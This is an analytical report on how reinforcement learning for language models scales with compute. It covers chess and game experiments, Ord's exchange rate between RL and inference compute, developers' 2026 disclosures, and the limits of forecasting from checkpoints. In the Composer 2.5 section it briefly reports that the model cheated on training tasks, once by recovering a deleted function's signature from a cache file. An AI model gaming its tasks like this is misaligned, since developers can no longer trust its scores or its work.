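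They also found that, with the total number of training examples held fixed, the model did about as well when it saw each problem 25 times as when it saw 25 times as many problems once each. It clearly overfit only at 100 repetitions. Within one subject, the amount of practice mattered more than the number of distinct problems, which is evidence against using the number of environments to measure experience.

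However, training on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests but had little effect on coding and science questions, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. A developer who wants broad improvement may therefore need many kinds of problems, even if it doesn't need many of each.

### The contribution of pretraining

All these curves start from a pretrained model, and the next generation will start from a better one. Measuring how much this matters requires many models with different amounts of pretraining, which is too expensive with ordinary text at the scale of leading models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead. They pretrained small language models on records of human games, trained them on examples of reasoning in chess moves, and then applied RL to chess puzzles, for which a program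 can check every move. Their main analysis uses 36 RL runs, starting from models with 20 to 680 million parameters and varying amounts of pretraining.

Most of the runs ended well before they levelled off, so Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to each. Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining also solved more puzzles after a given amount of RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 depending on the amount. Models with more pretraining data also improved faster during RL, and in most versions of the fit, ten times more pretraining data added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

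They combined these results into one law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T)·log10(C/Cref)

Here L is the prediction error after pretraining, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the RL compute. To test the formula, the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points when they also had to predict L, and 1.0 when they used its measured value. They then left out all the runs of one model size at a time. The error was between 1.3 and 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes, but 4.8 points for the largest. Only the largest size required a forecast for models larger than any in the remaining data, which is the kind of forecast people want for AI.

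The ceilings were again the hardest to estimate, because only the smallest models trained for long enough to level off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with better pretraining. Shen and colleagues think they would need about ten times more RL compute per run to measure the ceilings of the larger models.

Better pretraining raises the slope as well as the starting point, so a forecaster who applies one generation's slope to the next will probably underestimate the gain. A forecast that adds separate contributions from pretraining and RL would miss this interaction. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model that they pretrained mostly on mathematical text, with checkpoints from 10 to 200 billion tokens. That makes the direction of the effect fairly credible, but its size could be very different in models hundreds of times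 larger.

### Whether RL adds abilities

The importance of pretraining depends partly on what RL does, which is disputed. One view is that RL makes a model more likely to use abilities it already has, so the pretrained model limits how much RL can improve performance. The other is that RL can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, so more and better training could keep raising that limit.

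The usual test gives the model many attempts. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts is correct. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with RL did better than their base models with one attempt, but worse with a large number. The developers of ProRL, a method for longer RL training, reported the same year that RL can widen the range of problems a model solves. Cheng and colleagues found both patterns after RL on mathematics problems:

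| Model and benchmark | Pass@1, before and after RL | Pass@1024, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16% → 33% | 90% → 83% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 12% → 24% | 77% → 83% |
| Qwen, BoxNet (planning) | 4% → 10% | 34% → 51% |
| Gemma, BoxNet (planning) | 9% → 7% | 16% → 30% |

The AIME changes are very weak evidence for either side. Each year's set has only 30 problems, and the fall in 2024 comes from two that the base model had solved three times and once, respectively, in 1,024 attempts each. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. The BoxNet results are harder to dismiss. On one problem, Google's Gemma model went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. Even so, the initial failures show only that its true success rate was probably below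 0.3%, not that it was zero.

Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to classify the strategies in thousands of solutions. After RL, Qwen used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. In 12.7% of its solutions, it used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. The base model might have used some of those strategies if given more attempts.

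In chess, Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability of each move much more directly. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

RL can only strengthen successes that occur during training, so their rarity matters in practice. Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) estimate in *CoScale-RL* that a model with a success rate of 0.1% on a problem may need at least 10,000 attempts at it to get a stable training signal. They trained a very weak model of 0.5 billion parameters on several worked solutions to each hard problem, then used RL with more attempts per problem. Its pass rate on one mathematics test rose from 2.6% to 14.2%, compared with 5.8% under their version of the recipe from Khatri and colleagues. Some of the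 worked solutions came from a much stronger model, so the gain was not due to RL alone, but the result shows that this model could score higher than it did under the other recipe.

The dispute over whether RL only reweights existing abilities may matter less for near-term forecasts than it seems to. After RL, Qwen solved 33% of the AIME 2024 problems on a typical first attempt, while the base model had found correct answers to 90% of them in 1,024 attempts. Some of those answers were probably lucky, but even if RL only reweights, it still had a lot of room to raise first-attempt scores. If that view is right, the limit will appear later, when first-attempt scores approach what the base model can do with many attempts. Raising that limit would then require better pretraining.

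### Longer ranges in games

Game-playing programs need much less compute to train than language models, so researchers can vary the amount over a far wider range. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, describe two earlier studies. Jones (2021) showed that the Elo ratings of AlphaZero-type programs, which learn board games by playing against themselves, rise predictably with training compute, and that this relationship changes predictably with the size of the game. Hilton and colleagues (2023) studied single-agent games, in which the average score often rises unevenly. They measured each agent by the smallest amount of compute needed to produce an equally good one. This measure is useful for deciding how to divide compute between a larger model and more training, but it can't be used to forecast performance because it is itself an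 amount of compute.

Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found a way to use Elo ratings for such games. They had every trained agent play the same 1,024 test levels, and counted one agent as beating another on a level if it got a higher score. They then fitted a straight line to the Elo rating of the best agent against the logarithm of compute, in two games called Starpilot and Craftax. The data covered budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 arithmetic operations, and they tested the forecasts at 10 and 100 times the largest of these:

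| Game | Operations | Forecast Elo | Actual Elo | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10^18 | 1,152 | 1,111 | +41 |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043 | 2,088 | −45 |
| Starpilot | 10^19 | 1,392 | 1,312 | +80 |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,267 | 2,186 | +81 |

An agent with an 80-point lead would win about 61% of the time, so these are good forecasts for a hundredfold extrapolation. The error is about a sixth of the improvement the line predicted between 10^17 and 10^19 operations.

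Between 10^18 and 10^19 operations, the last tenfold increase in compute, scores rose less than the line predicted. At the model sizes that the fitted laws recommended for each budget, the Craftax score rose by 123 points instead of 224, and the Starpilot score by 210 instead of 241. Returns may have begun to diminish, at least in Craftax. However, Zheng and colleagues trained only the recommended setup at 10^19, so a better one may exist, which could explain some of the shortfall.

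Average game score extrapolated much worse than Elo. In Starpilot, a line fitted the scores well but gave a poor forecast, and in Craftax a line did not fit the scores. But Elo ratings only measure agents relative to one another, so the Elo forecast could not have shown that the largest Craftax agent would achieve 54.0% on the game's standard benchmark, more than double the previous published record of 20.6%. Converting a rating into a pass rate would add further error.

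The Craftax results also contain irregularities that a smooth trend can hide. A larger model beat a smaller one at 10^14 operations, fell behind it at three times that compute, and led again at ten times. Zheng and colleagues think the agents were losing their skill at fighting enemies as they learned to find the way into a dungeon, which was more rewarding. For this reason, they left the 10^14 results out of some of their Craftax fits. They also doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law.

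### Distance tested and distance needed

Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A forecast for the next generation may therefore have to cover a tenfold increase in compute, and a forecast for the generation after that a 100-fold increase. The published tests on language models extend a single run by a factor of two to three, which is less than half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

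The game experiments cover the full hundredfold range of compute, but they use small networks trained from scratch and measure performance on a scale with no upper limit. They make it more plausible that RL returns are predictable over that range, but they don't provide an error bar that applies to a language model's pass rate. They also include only two forecasts over that range, both of which were too high.

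Farmer and Lafond checked whether their stated intervals for costs contained the outcome as often as they should, but none of these studies does the same. Khatri and colleagues' margin of 0.02 describes how much the fitted ceiling varies between repeats of the same run. It doesn't account for the formula being wrong, or for someone finding another fix like the one that raised the ceiling by 0.09.

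A harder test would need no new training. Someone with the scores from the 100,000-hour run could fit a curve to the first 10,000 hours and forecast the rest. According to the final fit, the model had made only 46% of its gain by then, so the forecaster would have to estimate the ceiling before seeing most of the curve's bend. Khatri and colleagues report only fits that use data up to at least 50,000 hours for this run. Even this run, their longest, is too short to test a hundredfold forecast, because the fitting data would have to end at 1,000 hours and they normally discard the first 1,500 as too irregular to fit. Commercial models span wider ranges of RL compute, but their developers changed many other things at the same time.

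## Returns to training and inference compute across released models

Leading AI developers have increased RL compute by far more than academic groups can afford, so their released models are the main evidence on how increases of 100-fold or more affect language models. Developers usually publish only a graph or two at a model's launch, often without absolute numbers, and outsiders have to work out the rest. The most detailed public attempt is *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) by Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford. Ord concludes that a given proportional increase in compute improves performance much less when applied to RL than to inference, and that by late 2025 developers had nearly reached the end of the stage in which scaling RL was cheap.

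### Slopes from OpenAI's graphs

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published graphs of the model's pass rate on AIME, a mathematics competition, against RL compute and against inference compute. Each graph has a logarithmic compute axis covering about a factor of 100, and the points lie fairly close to a straight line. Ord estimates from the graphs that the pass rate rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute.

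The inference line rises by 30 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute and the RL line by 16.5, which Ord treats as half the slope. At half the slope, going from 20% to 80% takes four orders of magnitude instead of two, so RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold. Without the rounding, it would have to grow by 60/16.5 = 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300-fold.

OpenAI published a longer RL graph when it launched o3 in April 2025. It uses a different version of AIME and covers three orders of magnitude of training compute for o1 and one more for o3. Over the whole 10,000-fold range, the pass rate rises from about 26% to 88%.

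| Graph | Increase in compute | Pass rate | Points per tenfold increase | Log-odds per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100-fold | 20% → 80% | 30 | 1.39 |
| o1, RL | 100-fold | 33% → 66% | 16.5 | 0.69 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000-fold | 26% → 88% | 15.5 | 0.76 |

The choice of scale hardly affects the estimate, at least in the middle of the range. In log-odds (last column), going from 20% to 80% would take 4.0 orders of magnitude of RL compute at the slope of the o1 graph and 3.7 at the slope of the o3 graph.

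Ord's rule is that multiplying RL compute by k gives the same gain as multiplying inference compute by √k. A 10-fold increase in RL compute therefore matches about a 3-fold increase in inference compute, and a 10,000-fold increase matches a 100-fold increase.

OpenAI's graphs of performance against output length offer a partial check. According to Ord, o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. On a line that rises by 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens, a threefold saving is worth about 14 points, so o3 should score roughly that much higher than o1 at equal token counts in the middle of the range. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, the software engineering benchmark. This would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but it doesn't really test the rule because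 Ord infers that increase from the pattern and has no separate figure for it.

Ord also compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, the model that Anthropic probably built it from. At the same output length, Sonnet 3.6 scored only slightly below Sonnet 3.7's trend line. Most of the improvement came from Sonnet 3.7's ability to use outputs about 30 times longer effectively. RL made those longer outputs useful, but they add to the cost of every answer.

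### Why RL might have a shallow slope

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a companion essay by Ord, suggests that RL gives a model very little information to learn from. In pretraining, each token provides up to 16 bits of information, but about 3 bits for most of the run. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns at most one bit from a whole attempt, which might take 10,000 tokens on a mathematics problem and over a million on a long software task. The essay estimates that RL provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per unit of compute than pretraining.

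These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, as the essay acknowledges, and some bits are much more useful than others. Knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful, unlike knowing the exact wording of a careless internet comment. Developers can also give partial credit, which provides more than one bit per attempt.

A constant inefficiency would not explain the shallow slope. If a model always learned a thousandth as much per unit of RL compute, the RL line would shift three orders of magnitude to the right on a logarithmic axis but keep the same slope. The line would flatten only if RL became less efficient as training continued.

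Longer outputs could explain why performance rises more slowly with RL compute than with inference compute. Suppose the average length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of training steps so far. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If the pass rate rises steadily with the logarithm of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with attempts of constant length. Ord's slopes for RL and inference differ by about the same factor, though nobody knows whether they would match if attempts stayed the same length. If this explanation is right, developers could recover some of the loss by keeping outputs short.

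### How far to trust the slopes

In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that RL helps largely by letting models use longer outputs, and that adding inference often seems more efficient than adding RL on tasks a model can already solve with more inference. But it recommended treating the 10,000-fold figure with "a grain of salt", because outsiders were estimating slopes from a few points on graphs whose compute axes have no numbers.

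Ord reproduces a later OpenAI version of the o1 graphs with relative compute marked on the axes, which confirms the factor of 100. The slopes are still uncertain, because a single year's AIME has only 30 problems and errors of four points are quite possible. If the true gains were 64 points for inference and 29 for RL, instead of 60 and 33, RL compute would have to increase about 26,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. If they were 56 and 37, it would have to increase about 1,100-fold.

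All the RL curves come from one company and one benchmark family. Ord knows of no published OpenAI training curves for other benchmarks and says companies often keep such data confidential. Ord argues that the other leading companies can't be scaling much better, because their models are about as good as OpenAI's. This is weak evidence, since a company with better RL and worse pretraining could produce models of similar quality.

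AIME is also nearly useless for measuring further progress. Adding another 15.5 points to o3's 88% would exceed 100%, and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that the model of the same name scored 97.0% on the 2025 competition. Ord presumes that the straight lines are the middle of an S-curve. Extending the estimate will require RL curves on harder tests.

Another objection is that developers may change the pretrained model between generations. This could affect comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5, but it doesn't affect the o1 graphs if they describe a single model in training. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes a commercial coding model in which lower prediction error before RL led to better performance after it, as Shen and colleagues found in chess. The objection is reasonable, but it gives no reason to expect higher returns. If GPT-5 started from a better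 pretrained model than o3, some of its saving in tokens came from pretraining, and RL contributed less than Ord's rule implies.

Epoch AI's strongest objection is that RL methods have probably improved since o1 and o3, in large part through better and more varied tasks. RL was a small part of OpenAI's training costs at the time, so the company had little reason to use it efficiently. In the small-scale experiment, a newer method more than doubled the slope. If OpenAI doubled its RL slope and its inference slope stayed the same, RL would be about as effective as inference for a given proportional increase in compute. Developers have also put much of their effort into extending RL to new subjects, and a mathematics benchmark doesn't measure those gains.

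The o3 graph gives a little evidence on whether better methods steepen the returns to compute, because it covers both o1 and o3. Its average slope is 15.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, against 16.5 in the o1 graph, though in log-odds it is slightly steeper. The two graphs use different versions of AIME, and most of the o3 graph's range is o1's training, so the comparison rules out only a very large improvement. There are no comparable graphs for later models, whose methods had more time to improve.

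### Why a tenfold increase was cheap

Even poor returns can be a bargain when the input costs almost nothing. Ord supposes that o1's RL used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, and o3's used 10%. The total then went from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining, so a tenfold increase in RL raised the whole bill by only 9%. The same proportional increase costs much more from a higher base:

| RL before, relative to pretraining | RL after a tenfold increase | Total before | Total after | Increase in total |
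|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09-fold |
| 10% | 100% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8-fold |
| 100% | 1,000% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5-fold |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2-fold |

At the slope of the o3 graph, the increase in RL compute in each row adds the same 15 or 16 points on AIME. The first increase would add little to a developer's costs, but the third would require several times as many chips or as much time. Ord estimates that by November 2025, developers had increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would raise the total cost about a million-fold.

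Ord then estimates how much RL compute would have to grow to match the jump from one numbered GPT model to the next, up to GPT-4. Each jump took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies, including Jones's work on board games, suggest that inference compute would have to grow about 1,000-fold for the same gain. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as inference, so it would have to grow a million-fold. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, this would mean replacing every GPU with five data centres as large as the original one and using five years of the world's electricity.

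The figure of one million is far less certain than the figure of 10,000, because any error in the exchange rate between RL and inference changes the exponent. If RL needs 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude as inference, rather than twice as many, the figure falls to about 32,000. If it needs the same number, the figure is 1,000. The conversion from inference to pretraining adds its own error and relies partly on evidence from board games. Ord calls the result an educated guess and gives no interval. It is good evidence that just running o1's recipe for longer will not repeat the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but much weaker evidence about what RL will do with better recipes.

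Once RL accounts for half of training compute, it can still grow, but only about as fast as the total. Moving the rest of the training budget from pretraining to RL could at most double RL compute once. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that OpenAI's overall computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At those rates, RL compute would take 17 to 20 months to grow tenfold, while OpenAI made a similar increase between launches seven months apart. At the o3 graph's slope, gains on a comparable benchmark would slow from about 27 points a year to between 9 and 11.

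### RL's share of training compute

How close developers are to this point depends on how much of their training compute already goes to RL, and only scattered figures are available. The 1% and 10% in the example are Ord's illustrations, not OpenAI's numbers. The clearest claim from a leading American company is a graph that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, in which the bars for pretraining and RL look about equally tall. xAI has published no numbers to support the graph. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 operations in total, so RL would account for about 2.5×10^26 if the split were equal. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably close.

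DeepSeek (2025) reports that post-training for its V3.2 model, meaning everything after pretraining, had a budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. DeepSeek presents this as unusually large for an open model and attributes some of the weakness of other open models to spending too little on post-training. The budget covers more than the final RL run, since DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and programming.

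The highest public figure comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, reports that Cursor's launch graphic attributed about 85% of the total compute in its Composer 2.5 model to Cursor's own additional training and RL. The remaining 15% would be what the Chinese company Moonshot used to train the open model Cursor started from, which would mean Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot. But the 85% covers both RL and continued pretraining on code, with no breakdown between them. Cursor also had an unusual reason to favour later training, since it could download the pretrained model.

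The best share of compute for RL may also depend on the size of the budget. Shen and colleagues used their chess models to look for the best split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. With small budgets, nearly all the compute should go to pretraining, because RL on a weak model achieves little. As the budget grew, further pretraining helped less and RL became more worthwhile. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%. These percentages may not hold for models thousands of times larger, but the trend suggests that a rising RL share partly reflects efficient use of compute, so it doesn't prove that pretraining has stopped working.

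RL's share of computation also understates its share of cost. Chips spend much of an RL run generating attempts one token at a time, which leaves much of their arithmetic capacity unused. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining achieves 15–35% of a chip's peak speed, while RL achieves 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. At the midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, an operation in RL costs about two or seven times as much as one in pretraining, depending on which RL range is used. A model with equal numbers of operations in each would therefore have spent between two-thirds and seven-eighths of its training money on RL, so the cheap phase ends sooner when measured in dollars than in operations.

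Denain and Wu also found that companies had room in their budgets for larger final training runs. These runs accounted for only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and for 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A tenfold increase in RL compute, starting from parity with pretraining, makes a final run 5.5 times as expensive. OpenAI could have covered that increase by raising final runs from 10% to 55% of its R&D compute budget, but it would have had to give up half of its other research, including experiments that improve RL methods.

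### What more inference buys

If more RL becomes expensive, developers can still increase inference compute. A hundredfold increase in output length often raises a reasoning model's benchmark score from about 20% to 80%. Ord finds this rate of improvement for Sonnet 3.7 on AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract visual puzzles. But some models level off below 80%, and some improve at a different rate, often a slower one.

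DeepSeek tested longer reasoning by training a variant of V3.2, called Speciale, with a weaker length penalty during RL. Speciale performed about as well as Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek also restricted its training to reasoning tasks and added data on mathematical proofs, so longer outputs explain only part of the improvement.

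A developer can also use several attempts instead of one long one. Epoch AI points out that Ord's estimates mostly leave this out, so the returns to inference may be even better than they suggest. The gains depend on how success rates vary between problems, as well as on having a checker. Suppose that the checker recognises every correct answer, that half of the problems have a 10% success rate per attempt, and that the other half have a rate of 0.01%:

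| Independent attempts | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 82% |

The curve flattens at about 55% near 1,000 attempts only because the model has solved the easier half of the problems and few of the harder half. Someone who stopped there would probably conclude that repeated attempts had reached a ceiling. If the success rate on the harder half were zero, the ceiling would be real, and the first three or four rows would look almost the same. A developer without a checker might choose the most common answer, but then more attempts never help on problems where the model's most common answer is wrong.

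Parallel attempts use as much compute as sequential reasoning of the same total length, but users don't wait as long. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a mode in which several agents reason in parallel and work together on a problem. Meta reports that this mode gets better results than a single agent thinking for longer, with a similar delay. The mode scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

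RL can also raise the level of performance at which more inference stops helping. Epoch AI notes that RL has enabled models to do tasks, including many of METR's, that they could not have done before with any amount of inference, so there is no exchange rate for those tasks. Ord's rule applies where both models can make progress, which covers the middle of AIME better than it covers tasks at the limit of what models can do. Forecasters should therefore be careful about using it to predict new dangerous capabilities.

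### Recurring costs and one-off costs

Developers pay for training once and for inference at every use. Ord therefore expects that shifting compute from training to inference will cause a lasting rise in the cost of using advanced AI. If a model needs 30 times more tokens per answer, adding customers doesn't spread the cost, because every answer needs the extra tokens. Falling inference prices offset this over time, but the first users of a new capability still pay more.

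The distinction between training and inference compute weakens when developers train on a model's outputs. A developer can run very long reasoning once, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model to produce them directly. DeepSeek similarly used specialist models to write training data for the final V3.2 model, which then performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and further RL closed the gap. Running the specialists used inference compute, but its purpose was training. Ord's comparison leaves out this route. It probably works best where long reasoning is mostly a search for an answer, since a task that needs 500 separate actions will still need most of them after training.

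RL can also shorten outputs. Meta penalised long reasoning when it trained Muse Spark. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by reasoning longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved again as its outputs lengthened. A forecast that assumed outputs always lengthen with more RL would have missed the drop in token use.

Ord's rule also implies how much a developer should spend on RL. Let R be spending on RL and B be spending on inference over the model's lifetime. If performance stays fixed, each tenfold increase in R cuts the necessary tokens by a factor of √10, so B = c/√R for some constant c. The total, R + c/√R, is lowest when R = B/2. A developer that expects to spend $10 billion running a model should therefore spend about $5 billion on RL, regardless of what pretraining cost.

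This calculation is crude because it assumes that the slopes hold outside the range of the graphs and that a new model won't replace the old one early. But it suggests that RL scaling won't stop at parity with pretraining, even though it is no longer cheap beyond that point. Ord notes that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them. If usage keeps growing, a company could reasonably take RL well past parity just to save on inference.

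In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Its estimate combined chip sales with an index of how well chips perform at inference. If people ran the same number of tasks as before, each task could use 4.6 times as much inference. At the slope of the o1 graph, that would add about 20 percentage points, compared with 12 from the growth in raw computing capacity alone.

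However, the number of tasks people run is not fixed. Epoch AI also found in May that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. It warned that a shortage is likely if the trends continue, especially for agents that work with very long inputs. Users willing to pay would face higher prices for the best models, and ordinary users would move to smaller ones. The 4.6-fold figure therefore measures the inference available, and the amount used on a typical task could rise more slowly or even fall.

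### What developers disclosed in 2026

In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from increasing RL compute by another factor of 10 or 100, after which scaling RL would no longer be cheap. Others sounded much more confident. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that more RL compute was producing major gains and that the leading companies were focused on increasing it. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that performance on a wide variety of tasks rose in proportion to the logarithm of RL training time, as it had with pretraining.

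Meta's graphs from April show accuracy rising smoothly both on Muse Spark's training tasks and on a set of tasks it did not see in training, which partly addresses the worry that its training scores overstated progress. Microsoft AI's graphs from June show steady gains over thousands of training steps on AIME, hard programming problems and SWE-bench Verified. These graphs begin at an unusually low level because Microsoft used no reasoning examples from other models to get started. They also come from specialist models, one for science and mathematics and one for coding, and improving a single subject is easier than improving everything at once.

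These results are consistent with Ord's calculation, which assumes logarithmic returns. A straight line on a logarithmic axis doesn't resolve the dispute over how steep the line is and how much the next tenfold increase costs. Meta and Microsoft AI also report their gains by training step, and the gains would look smaller against compute if outputs lengthened during training. Companies choose which graphs to publish, and they would be unlikely to feature a run that levelled off early in a launch announcement.

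Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes problems that a smooth curve may not show. During RL, the model began to solve most of its training tasks, which left it little to learn from. Cursor selected and created harder tasks during the run, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. Some of these tasks asked the model to rebuild a feature that Cursor had removed from a program. The model sometimes cheated, once by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Developers therefore have to increase the supply of good tasks and reliable checks along with compute. Successful cheating can also raise the training score, which is a reason to trust scores on separate tests more.

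Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. This is consistent with Ord's view that a company can't rely on RL alone for long, but it is weak evidence because Cursor may want to stop depending on another company's pretrained model.

The large improvements in AI models in 2026 are consistent with both Ord's forecast and the optimists'. Ord left room for another 10- to 100-fold increase in RL compute. At the compute growth rates of 2024 and 2025, even a company that started 2026 at parity would have increased its RL compute only four- or fivefold by the end of the year. The forecasts differ more about the following years, when RL compute can grow only as fast as companies' budgets and chips allow.

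Those budgets are growing quickly too. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute spending at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. A company willing to spend that much may well pay for a tenfold increase in RL compute even though it is no longer cheap. Developers could resolve much of the disagreement about the returns to RL compute by publishing their existing graphs with compute on the horizontal axis and disclosing how much they spent on pretraining.

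## Forecasting from a handful of data points

A learning curve for RL needs a series of models, each with a known amount of RL compute and a score comparable with the previous model's. Developers publish so little that the series is very short. On a strict count, it has about three steps between models, and they come from three different companies.

### What is public

The best-known step is OpenAI's tenfold increase in compute from o1 to o3. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that OpenAI's graph almost certainly shows RL compute and not total compute, since an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute already scored about 25% on AIME. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how it measures this compute or how much either model used. It is also uncertain whether both models started from the same pretrained model. Kourabi and Patel write that o1, o3 and the GPT-5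 series all started from GPT-4o, while Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* says it is very possible that o3 started from GPT-4.1. If o3 did start from GPT-4.1, some of its gain came from pretraining.

GPT-5 doesn't provide another step, because Ord inferred its increase in RL compute from the very improvement that the series is meant to explain.

The coding company Cognition provides a rare pair of models with the same pretrained base. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods and infrastructure gave the company two orders of magnitude more RL compute than it had for SWE-1.5, and that the new model scores 11% higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. The news site AIGazine, which isn't a strong source, gives the scores as 40.1% and 51.7%. If those figures are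 right, log-odds rose by 0.47, or 0.23 per tenfold increase in compute, which is less than a third of the slope in OpenAI's AIME graphs. The slope could be steeper, because the preview came from an unfinished run that may not have used all the extra compute. But Cognition also improved its recipe and training tasks, so compute alone may have contributed less.

Other disclosures add little to the series:

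| Models | What is known about RL compute | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 → o3 | Tenfold increase | Pretrained model may have changed |
| Grok 3 → Grok 4 | Roughly tenfold increase | xAI published bars without numbers |
| SWE-1.5 → SWE-1.6 | Up to a hundredfold increase | Unfinished run and a new recipe |
| o3 → GPT-5 | Nothing published | Estimate of the increase relies on the scores |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 142,000 GPU-hours, including a separate run for R1-Zero | No earlier model with a known amount |
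| MiniMax-M1 | About 258,000 GPU-hours | Both versions come from one run |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 GPU-hours | Learned from R1's outputs before RL |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 10^20 operations | Learned from o3-mini's outputs before RL |

Fitting one line across companies would make the forecast worse. Epoch AI estimates that Llama-Nemotron Ultra's RL took about 10^23 operations, over a thousand times as many as Phi-4-reasoning's. But both models were first trained on reasoning written by models that had already had a lot of RL, and neither figure includes the RL of those earlier models. Since both have impressive scores, a reader could wrongly conclude from the line that a thousandfold increase in RL achieves very little.

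### Many checkpoints, few generations

A training run can produce dozens of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, but they are not separate observations for a forecast. MiniMax released two versions of M1, one of them an intermediate stage in the training of the other, and reports scores of 55.6% and 56.0% on SWE-bench, a difference of about two tasks in 500. The small difference means that the later part of one run added little on one benchmark. Someone who mistook the versions for two generations might conclude that RL had stopped working.

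A smooth graph can make a forecast seem more reliable than it is. OpenAI's o3 graph covers a 10,000-fold range of compute but includes only one change of model. Checkpoints from the same run share a pretrained model, a set of tasks, a recipe and any bugs. If the recipe is unusually good, all the points will be high, and we can't tell from the smoothness of the curve how well the next recipe will do.

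A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much evidence the checkpoints contain. If each of several runs supplies n checkpoints, and the deviations of any two checkpoints in the same run have a correlation of ρ, each run is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With 20 checkpoints and a correlation of 0.9, that is 1.1. Three such runs have 60 points on the graph but are worth about 3.3 observations.

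The resulting error bars can be far too narrow. Suppose checkpoints deviate from the trend by 0.05 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, but generations deviate by 0.3. If a forecaster uses 0.05, their 90% intervals will contain the next generation's result only about 22% of the time. Such a gap is realistic, since Khatri and colleagues' precision fix moved their fitted ceiling by more than four times their margin of error for repeats of a run.

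### Errors in the compute estimates

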